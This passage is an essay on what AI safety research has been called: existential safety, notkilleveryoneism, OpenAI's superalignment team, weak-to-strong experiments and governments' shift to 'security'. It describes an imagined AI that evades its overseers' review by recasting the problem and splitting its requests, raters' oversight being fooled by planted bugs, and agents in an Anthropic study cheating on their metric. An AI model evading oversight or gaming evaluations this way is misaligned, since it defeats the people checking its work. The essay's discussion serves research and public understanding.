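The first objections came within months, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo was choosing a title for a series of introductory posts. One commenter relayed Critch's argument against "AI safety" and suggested "AI existential safety from first principles", but also reported someone else's objection that no field has a three-word name. Natural language processing is a counterexample, although its practitioners call it NLP.

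Ngo accepted the argument but preferred "AGI safety". He thought AGI would be so momentous that any discussion of its safety would be about survival by default, and that a title with "extinction" in it would use up his "weirdness points". He asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI. Another commenter replied that he had done so himself, in a book chapter on catastrophes that kill ten million people or more.

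A commenter on Krueger's 2023 note raised the more practical objection that people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", and then think of self-driving cars again, or of "community safety", which means dealing with harassment. The commenter half-seriously proposed a much blunter name, similar to "AI notkilleveryoneism". Another reader thought the worry about cars was out of date, because leading AI labs rarely worked on them any more, and doubted that any name could stay precise and also become popular. In this reader's view, a term for catastrophe becomes mainstream only if the idea does, and people will dilute its meaning along the way, though "existential risk" seemed a safer choice than "catastrophic risk".

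A third commenter pointed out that "existential" is misleading if it includes futures in which humanity survives. The institute's definition has this problem, but ARCHES avoids it by covering only extinction.

Krueger suggested that researchers describe their technical work directly and keep "existential safety" for the problem that motivates them and the community that forms around it. He didn't think anyone could yet clearly define technical existential safety research. His suggestion seems sensible, but it makes the name less effective at setting the field apart, since someone who trains chatbots to refuse requests can join the community by citing existential safety as their motive.

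### Who took it up

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to make the term official. It announced a $25 million grants programme for AI existential safety and has run fellowships since 2021. In August 2026 the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page listed 15 fellows: eight from the class of 2022, three from 2023, two from 2024 and two from 2025. In October its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page listed four more. The institute is taking no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and has given no date for resuming. The PhD classes have shrunk, but these are small numbers from one funder and may reflect its budget more than the term's popularity.

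The fellowship also separates fellows from the AI companies. Fellows must agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build AGI without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

The name has been less successful at separating subjects. Casper, who rejects such a separation, was a fellow in the class of 2022. The papers listed under "AI Safety Papers" on the Future of Life Institute page include a benchmark of socially harmful requests and a study of how content moderation differs between countries. These may well belong to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk, but an outsider reading the titles would find the same mix of subjects that the name was supposed to separate.

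The Future of Life Institute also keeps a list of university researchers, including Russell and Krueger. Its *AI Existential Safety Community* page invites researchers who want AI to be "safe, ethical, and beneficial", which could describe almost anyone in the field. One member's guest post is about AI in education and keeping children safe online.

Scholars have used the term more strictly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) adopts Critch's November 2020 definition and uses "AI existential safety" as the name of the whole field, including work that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did in the 2000s. Applying the term to that earlier work makes the term look older than it is.

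Others besides Gal have declined the term "AI existential safety". AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* says that the site uses "AI safety" when it means existential risk, and that people "sometimes" use the longer phrase for extinction-scale risks. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a researcher objects to "safety" altogether, because it makes one part of the problem sound like the whole and suggests that a useless but harmless AI would be a success. That researcher says "alignment" instead, but expects to need a new word soon. Krueger still tells people that he works on existential safety, but he said in 2026 that "AI safety" has again become shorthand for it.

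## What was "AI notkilleveryoneism" meant to say?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* in October 2022. He expected to need a replacement for "alignment", and by March 2023 he was using one. His technical post *Deep Deceptiveness* introduces its subject as "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The new word is a deliberately blunt name for work to stop AI from killing all humans. Soares put "alignment" in brackets after it, presumably so that readers would know which field he meant.

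The post illustrates what he wanted the word to cover. Soares imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab, and whose developers have trained it to shut down any deceptive thought. It notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. Human operators stop to read them, but the AI can't consider how to avoid this review because that would be a deceptive thought. So it restates the problem as an abstract puzzle about a network, a format it has used for strategy games, where the training against deception never applied. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI has got around its overseers by combining habits of thought that are each harmless and useful. Soares calls the details implausible but expects real systems to have the same weakness. Changing the rules about what a chatbot may say would not affect this problem.

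### Yudkowsky's complaint

Ben Landau-Taylor wrote in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium, 2025) that Yudkowsky coined the word "in an attempt to establish a name that could not be co-opted". In a LessWrong discussion of the name change, someone asked who had taken over "AI safety". Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the term now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". The commenters took this as a reference to Gebru and her allies, and one objected that people usually call that group's work AI ethics, not AI safety.

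This is mostly a complaint about academic fashion, not about chatbots that refuse requests. Journals and funders like certain topics, and outsiders can relate to them without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. "Academic-left" adds a political grievance, and "short-term" marks the topics as problems of existing systems.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation a year after Soares's post. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) quotes him as wanting one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He said these are different risks and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also said that most people who work on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk", and guessed that they were trying to broaden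 any word for work against extinction to stop that work.

He offered no evidence of such a plan, and a more ordinary explanation is that some people wanted bias included because they believed AI safety had always had a broad meaning. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued this openly. She told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had done the foundational work on AI safety and had always defined it broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. "Always" goes too far, given how catastrophe researchers were using the term before ChatGPT.

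In the same article, someone other than Yudkowsky expresses the fear of looking like censors. This person, who had attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI, worried that lumping content moderation together with protection against bioweapons could make "AI safety" synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". The investor Mike Solana, a frequent critic of content moderation, thought the confusion was deliberate and helped people preoccupied with diversity. So by 2024 some people wanted to separate extinction from content policy for the reason Yitz had given. Yudkowsky's own remarks are closer to Critch's and Krueger's worry about dilution, but more hostile towards the people he blamed for it.

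### Why the word is so ugly

"AI notkilleveryoneism" describes an outcome in plain English, so a listener can tell whether a piece of work has anything to do with it. An image generator's maker can say that a filter on nude pictures improves "safety", and a chatbot's maker can say that training has made it more "aligned", but neither could claim better notkilleveryoneism without sounding ridiculous. The word is also too clumsy and faintly comic to be useful to anyone who wants a respectable label for something else.

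One LessWrong commenter's reason for drawing the line at killing was that almost everyone in recorded history would agree on whether somebody had obeyed the rule "don't kill everyone". The meaning of "don't say mean things" changes quickly, and people disagree about it even now. The commenter also thought the two rules lead to different engineering. A developer might want a chatbot that works out what its user intends and does it, or one that decides for itself whether to obey. Someone who wants the first kind has little reason to share a label with someone building the second.

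The word clearly excludes the erotic story and includes the agent that resists shutdown, at least if a more capable version could go on to kill everyone. The pathogen fits it even less well than it fits "existential safety", because a disease that left a single survivor would fall outside the word's literal meaning. So would a future in which AI permanently took control and kept people alive.

The term also doesn't describe what its users hope for. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares's larger aim was to use AI for the best possible long-term future. A May 2023 blog post titled *AI Notkilleveryoneism* welcomed the new openness about the danger but added that it "still feels weird" to say that more is at stake than the death of all humans. The additional stakes are presumably the future generations who would never exist.

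*Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay on LessWrong, defends leaving the distant future out of the term. It argues that ordinary people don't want AIs to murder them, while most have no settled opinions about the distant future, and that when there are several reasons to solve a problem, it is fair to start with the one people already accept. This seems right, and it gives the term an advantage over "existential", which a newcomer has to look up. But the essay's author, who wrote of "we doomers", said in the comments that he didn't use the word "notkilleveryoneism" himself.

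### Who used it

Most people who adopted the word were writing informally. Zvi Mowshowitz used it in his newsletters about AI, and a social media account has it in its name. Andreessen mentioned the renaming in his 2023 essay, and a member of OpenAI's superalignment team used the word for the team's work. In early 2023, the commenter who replied to Krueger with a blunter name had wanted to call the AI Alignment Forum "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", or a pronounceable variation of it. The word was still in use in 2025, when a reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* suggested that most people Landau-Taylor was criticising would agree to "Spend more money on AI Notkilleveryoneism research".

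Most institutions would probably find it hard to use a word like "notkilleveryoneism". MIRI has a post by Soares on its website that uses it, but Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. A professor would have a harder time using it in a grant application. AISafety.info, which explains the field to newcomers, lists the word among the less common terms and says that Yudkowsky and others have used it "facetiously".

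Landau-Taylor says that the term "failed to catch on among those it was intended to describe", and his essay contains some evidence for this. He names six organisations that he thinks are lobbying or campaigning for the cause, among them the Center for AI Safety, the Safe AI Forum and Pause AI. Two of the six have "safe" or "safety" in their names, and none has anything like "notkilleveryoneism". This fits with the other evidence, but it doesn't prove much by itself because organisations rarely change their names.

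The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point as "notkilleveryoneism" in words better suited to that audience. It also sounds like a warning, while the earlier term sounds like a joke.

Other writers still use the older terms. TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a founder of "the field of AI alignment". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, called Yudkowsky the central figure of "the AI safety community" in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile response to the book. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) used the phrase "existential risk" to introduce Soares. Even *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the specialist AI outlet Transformer, uses "AI safety" for researchers worried about existential risk.

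"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a poor name for researchers to use for themselves in job titles and papers. It is much better for explaining to outsiders what the work is for, since nobody who hears it will think of offensive language. But most readers of these publications won't have heard it.

### Does "everyone" claim too much?

A more serious objection came from a commenter on *Response to nostalgebraist*, who thought it less than 50% likely that an AI takeover would kill literally every human, though they saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. The commenter argued that an AI might be slightly kind, just as humans who met aliens would probably not kill them all. Or it might gain something by keeping people, for example if other beings valued them. Yudkowsky had said that he sometimes mentions the possibility of "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".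 The commenter replied that keeping people physically alive would not take an AI many more resources.

On this view, people say "kill literally everyone" because it is convenient, even though it is less accurate. The commenter compared "AI notkilleveryoneism" to "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Somebody might work to limit Vladimir Putin's power because it could lead to a war that killed more than ten million people. If they used that name for their work, listeners would ask whether they really expected Putin to kill every American, and they would have to say no.

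The essay's author replied that naming a problem doesn't imply a forecast. Someone can work on preventing human extinction without believing it is more than 90% likely, or even that it is the most likely result of a takeover. The logic holds, since fire brigades don't expect every house to burn down. The commenter accepted that people may hold such forecasts if they have considered the counterarguments, but still found the name misleading for anyone who thinks total extinction is not the typical result.

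How misleading the name is depends on who uses it. It fits the view of Yudkowsky, who has written that the hard part is getting the chance that advanced AI kills literally everyone below near-certainty, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The commenter expects many deaths but some survivors, and so would consider the death of everyone an unusual case. The name was meant to unite everyone who fears an AI catastrophe, but it contains a prediction that some of them reject. Even Soares's own standard doesn't quite match it. Following Yudkowsky, he called an AGI "safe" if deploying it had at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a threshold well short of everyone.

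### The "doomer" dispute

Because so few people adopted the new word, critics had to decide what to call the movement. The commenter who blamed Yudkowsky for the change wrote on LessWrong that anyone who used "AI safety" would be told the term now belonged to a different group with different politics, while anyone who used "doomers" would be told it was rude. If those were the only options, the commenter preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one, but would gladly switch once the movement agreed on a name and used it. The commenter argued that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year promoting a political programme, so others were bound to discuss it and needed a name for it.

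Landau-Taylor made much the same apology in 2025, writing that opponents had invented "AI Doomers", that many of the people it describes find it somewhat offensive, and that some had adopted it for lack of anything better. By then it was the only widely understood name. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse*, an article for a social science organisation, uses "doomer" as the ordinary opposite of "optimist". When the critics' name won, the people who fear a catastrophe lost a name that described their goal, "notkilleveryoneism", to one that describes a mood or a forecast.

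A reader of *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post against in-group vocabulary, argued that a silly name can still help build a movement, and gave "woke" as an example. But the reader credited this success to activists who used the word to rally people against a threat. This suggests that a silly name can be very useful to a movement's opponents, and "doomer" fits that pattern better than "notkilleveryoneism" does.

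### Would a better word last?

The LessWrong commenter thought "AI pessimist" was a reasonable candidate, but expected it to suffer the same "entryism" (people joining a group to change what it stands for) if it became popular. Landau-Taylor explains why this might happen to any good name. He says the people who fear extinction have the most sophisticated arguments and the endorsement of famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, so groups with smaller worries keep borrowing their labels to share in that authority. In his telling, the movement gave up "AI safety" for "AI alignment", lost that too, and then failed to agree on a new name.

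*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong question, reports that some people chose "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to include ethical and security concerns, though its author had seen this preference only in the community around LessWrong. But another participant recalled that MIRI had promoted "alignment" largely to get away from its own earlier term, "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that the movement abandoned "AI safety", but one reader wrote "Seems wrong" beside that claim, and the names of the organisations in the essay support that reader.

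Christiano put more of the blame on the movement's own broad definitions of "alignment". He liked the new word as a name for one narrow area, but he dismissed the complaint that outsiders had changed the meaning of the movement's terms. On his account, a popular name might keep its meaning if that meaning was narrow enough from the start. "Notkilleveryoneism" doesn't test this well, because it is both narrow and unpopular, and either could explain why nobody has adopted it for other purposes. "AI existential safety" is a slightly better test. It has a narrow meaning, but the range of subjects grouped under it grew anyway, and this didn't require anyone to broaden it deliberately.

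Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, suggested to Albergotti that people could rely less on umbrella terms and instead name their specific concern, such as deepfakes or open-weight models. This would prevent most misunderstandings, but a movement that raises money and lobbies governments still needs a name.

Even people who understood the term "notkilleveryoneism" could suspect its adherents of wanting control. Landau-Taylor knew exactly what it meant, and he distinguished the people it describes from those concerned with misinformation and bias, who in his view want to censor chatbots. But he put both groups among the factions that "seek to cripple" AI through regulation.

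## Did "superalignment" separate superintelligence research from chatbot policy?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and called the work "superalignment". Unlike "notkilleveryoneism", the name was suitable for a company to use publicly. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) defined the problem as how to ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent", and warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

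Near the end of the post, OpenAI made a distinction much like the one Christiano had asked for seven months earlier. It wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias and economic disruption. The team would therefore not decide questions such as whether ChatGPT should write an erotic story.

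OpenAI had already divided the work. Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. Once ChatGPT became a big product, practical alignment moved to many other teams and occupied more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, and scalable alignment became superalignment.

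Leike also told Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that monitoring for abuse and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it was trained to refuse, would stay with the ChatGPT product. But the two kinds of work still overlapped, because Leike wanted his own team to study why simple prompts could get around GPT-4's training. He thought the answer would show what a model really learns when people teach it not to do something.

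### Why human feedback stops working

Leike had a technical reason for the split. RLHF works only if the people who compare a model's answers can tell which is better. They usually can when the question is one of content policy. For example, a rater can see in a few seconds whether a chatbot has declined to write an erotic story.

If a much more capable system writes a huge and complicated program, the raters can't find every bug, so they will sometimes reward code with a hidden flaw. As Leike explained to Wiblin, this trains the system to avoid the mistakes people notice rather than mistakes in general. The system can also learn from the ratings which bugs people miss, and if it meant to deceive them, it could add a security hole of that kind. While people were watching, it would behave like a system that wanted to help, so more ratings of the same kind would not tell the two apart.

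TIME gave a business example in 2023. A chief executive asks a future model how to maximise profits and gets a plan too complex to evaluate. If she carries it out, profits might soar, or the model might be manipulating her to gain power for itself.

One of the team's main ideas was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI. It is very hard to find every bug in a large program, but much easier to check one that an AI assistant has pointed out. To measure progress, researchers could train a model to plant bugs and count how many a person with an assistant catches. Leike also wanted to train some models to deceive people, to learn whether the team's tests would expose them. He would give them a harmless goal, such as persuading someone to say a certain catchphrase.

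The larger plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at this research as a human, and have it work out how to align its more capable successors. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but was deeply sceptical of the plan. He wrote that if each AI aligns the next, flaws would build up as in a game of telephone. Leike replied in the comments that only the ideas need to pass from one model to the next. If a model suggests a better training method, people can use it to retrain that same model and get a better-aligned one. He also argued that if the smartest humans could solve the problem, an equally smart AI should be able to as well.

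Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, described the plan as building AGI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. He thought a human-level AI could run amok before it solved anything. Leike answered that making such a system trustworthy enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. He conceded that AI would soon automate machine-learning research in general, and said his team wanted to be ready to use AI for alignment research when that happened. Superalignment was therefore easy to distinguish from content policy but much harder to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable.

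### A small model teaches a large one

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an experiment on the problem of weak supervision. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence. They hoped that the large model would already be able to do the task from its earlier training, and that even a poor supervisor could bring out that ability.

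They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained the large model on these flawed labels. Finally, they trained the large model on correct answers instead, to find out the best it could do. The "performance gap recovered" is the fraction of the gap between the small model's score and the large model's best score that the large model closes when trained on the flawed labels. It is 0 if the large model only matches the small one. Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large one scores 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the flawed labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

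The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce its confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers barely helped, but results improved when the researchers had each model teach a somewhat larger one in sequence.

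The method did worst at predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. This supports Leike's argument only by analogy, and the researchers noted that the real problem could be harder. A superhuman model will know a lot about how people think, so it might learn to copy its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also read plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, while a superhuman model may have few examples of superhuman work to learn from.

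*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains some of these limits by deriving mathematical bounds on the student's errors. The bounds imply that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated. Training must also stop before the student starts to absorb the teacher's mistakes, a problem Burns and colleagues had seen in their own results.

By 2026, AI agents were doing this kind of research. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on two small open-weight models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%, which cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% on maths problems they had not worked on and 47% on coding.

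Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. More disappointingly, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, so this doesn't rule out the approach, but the near-perfect score came from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

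### Was censorship a reason for the name?

OpenAI's announcement does not mention censorship or explain why the company chose the name. Leike told Filan that with the name, the team wanted "to really emphasize that we are trying to align superintelligence" and did not mean to suggest that other work didn't matter.

Filan then asked how the team related to efforts such as reducing ChatGPT's use of slurs. Leike said that part of the reason for being at OpenAI was that he could work closely with its other teams. He added that if his team did its job well, its methods should be useful for aligning GPT-5. He did not use the question to distance his team from such efforts, as someone who feared being taken for a censor might have.

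Nat McAleese, a member of the team, put it more bluntly on Twitter, in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced: "Yes, this is the notkilleveryoneism team." He presumably used the word to tell people worried about extinction that the team shared their concern. Leike had a higher standard, at least for the future as a whole, telling Filan that it wasn't enough that "AI doesn't kill literally everyone" and that he wanted people to flourish.

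Neither the announcement nor Leike's explanation connects the name "superalignment" to complaints about censorship, and a wish to avoid confusion between two jobs is enough to account for it. One can still infer a link. ChatGPT's success had turned half of the old alignment team's work into product development, and OpenAI's product work included training models to refuse requests. If Leike's team had kept the name "alignment", it would have shared it with many colleagues who shaped what ChatGPT would say. Leike may also have known of Christiano's warning about a backlash, since the two had developed RLHF together.

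The reactions that Mowshowitz collected suggest the same thing. Alex Lawsen didn't love the word "superalignment", but he was glad that OpenAI was distinguishing this work from its current safety efforts and doing both. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur worried about extinction, wrote that what OpenAI had been calling alignment "wasn't what we needed to stay alive". Both were concerned about whether anyone was working on the right problem, as Critch and Krueger had been in 2020.

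Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the new team would be as separate as it sounded. He expected it to end up doing whatever was commercially useful, because companies need to steer their models better to sell them. Leike answered that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful right away, but that most of it probably would not.

### The end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

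About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said the company had never defined the promise, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that the computing power was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team. Other teams could therefore have used part of it, but that doesn't explain why the team at the centre of the effort had its requests turned down.

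OpenAI had given the research its own name and leaders, but the team still competed with the company's products for chips and, by Leike's account, lost out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and promised more safety work. According to Kahn, their plan put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about making later ones safe.

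### What researchers call the work now

People kept using the word "superalignment" for a time after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic later that month "to continue the superalignment mission", as quoted in *The Breaking Point* (2025). In June his former colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AGI would arrive soon. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) introduced him as an "ex-OpenAI Superalignment employee", using the word as a department's name.

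In its 2026 study, Anthropic used "scalable oversight" as the name for research on aligning models smarter than humans. OpenAI had used the term more narrowly in 2023, for the part of its superalignment plan in which AI helps people judge AI. Burns and colleagues had even contrasted scalable oversight with their own experiment, which was about getting good results from a supervisor who stays weak. Anthropic ran an experiment of the same design and described it as a stand-in for scalable oversight. Leike's goal of an automated alignment researcher has lasted better than his team's name, since it is now the title of Anthropic's study.

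In August 2026 Anthropic extended the work and had Claude train models to reduce "common alignment failures". Its examples were deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The word "alignment" here again covers both deception, one of the dangers that most worried Leike in 2023, and jailbreaks, which he had left to be fixed in product work on ChatGPT.

### How the name did on the three tests

Researchers used "superalignment" for themselves much more than they used "notkilleveryoneism". OpenAI advertised jobs under that name, and Burns and colleagues used it in a technical paper and in the name of their group. But the term was prominent because of a single company, which could drop it by reorganising.

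Outsiders could understand the name "superalignment" if someone explained it, and neither of these explanations would make a reader think of offensive language. In an opinion piece for The Information, Shapira wrote that it meant preventing superintelligent computers from "wreaking havoc", and quoted McAleese's blunter version. TIME called the team the most ambitious of OpenAI's "three safety teams", which put it back under the broad label of safety, but explained that its job was to keep AI under human control if AI surpassed human intelligence.

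The name offers less protection against the charge of censorship because it still contains the word "alignment". An essay in the online publication Reboot argues that alignment is censorship, whatever people call it, because its techniques make some outputs more likely and others less. The argument fits RLHF better than much of what Leike's team planned, such as looking inside a model to find out whether it is lying. But the team also wanted to make AI follow "human intent", and OpenAI's definition does not specify whose. Leike told Filan that his team's problem was how to align one AI system with one set of human values, and that which values to choose was a separate question. People who distrust the companies likely to choose those values have little reason to welcome a more reliable way of aligning AI with them.

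## Why did governments replace "safety" with "security"?

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Britain replaced it with "security", while the United States chose "standards and innovation". The US cabinet secretary in charge complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship.

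### Vance in Paris

Three days before the British change, the American vice-president J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (*Remarks*, 2025). He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Yudkowsky had also complained of "handwringing", but about the topics he thought had displaced extinction, whereas Vance was dismissing the whole subject of AI safety.

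He objected to safety rules mainly because of their effect on competition. When a dominant company asks for such rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Just before this he had warned of "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts", and just afterwards he mocked image generators that had made George Washington black. A listener could easily conclude that the same companies wanted both safety rules and censorship, though he didn't equate the two. He wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but he thought that keeping a predator away from a child was quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

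### The British institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department listed the risks it had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government raised free speech unprompted, whereas Critch, Yudkowsky and Leike had not mentioned it when they explained their own choice of words.

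Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked the institute to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Yet Kyle (2025) told Parliament on 24 February that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The published remit did shrink, even if he was right about how the staff spent their time. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's finding that the institute's website no longer mentioned "unequal outcomes" and that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience". Kyle said that other parts of his department would deal with bias.

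Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. Transformer attributed it to Britain trying to "suck up to Trump". Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, which fits this explanation. But the government was also launching a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, which it could hardly have arranged in the three days after Vance's speech. The speech therefore probably didn't cause the renaming, though the election that brought Vance to office may have.

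### The American institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

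Lutnick gave no example, and his complaint was an odd one to make about a safety institute, because he blamed security. He then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Lutnick treated security, the word London had just adopted, as both a pretext for censorship and a reason for the new center to exist, so replacing "safety" with "security" would not have answered his complaint.

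Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed the new name to Republicans' "aversion to the word 'safety'". An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the center's mission had shifted towards speed and global competition. The center's tasks partly support both views. It would still evaluate risks from cyber-attacks and from biological and chemical weapons, but the Department of Commerce also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that may have narrowed its work more than the new name did, because it is hard to demonstrate in advance that a future system will escape human control.

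In May 2026 the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The consortium of more than 280 organisations would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. The National (2026) noted that the Republican platform of 2024 had promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". But NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, and it evidently still accepted "bias" in a technical name, since another of the six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its name. That group works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.

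### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump took up the complaint about biased models in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order of 23 July. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third told a user not to misgender anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

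The order does not contain the word "safety". Trump blamed diversity, equity and inclusion, which he called "an existential threat to reliable AI", using an adjective that catastrophe researchers also use. The order is therefore poor evidence that his administration equated safety with speech control. The connection comes from what companies had done earlier. OpenAI had put both reducing bias and improving safety in the title of one post about DALL·E 2, so someone angry about altered images of Vikings had some reason to blame "safety".

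The administration had objected to companies shaping chatbots' answers, but the order also sets rules on what a model may say, much as a company's content policy does. The order applies only to models that the government buys, and a seller can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model's judgments.

### Who wanted the change?

Government officials decided to replace "safety" with "security". Kyle told Parliament "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and Lutnick acted under Trump's direction. A reader of Yitz's 2022 post had also suggested "security", but Kyle cited crime and national defence as his reasons.

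Some people who worried about catastrophe were pleased. Transformer argued that the institute was refocusing on catastrophic and existential risks. When the institute began in 2023, there was heavy pressure to count bias as part of AI safety. Transformer argued that this had backfired because Republicans would reject a whole package if they disliked one part of it, and that "security" might be less polarising. Yitz made a similar argument, but about losing support in Silicon Valley rather than in Congress.

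The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". He said it still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems", as well as the threat from "bad actors". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name than about the work, which he said "needs to go on", as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

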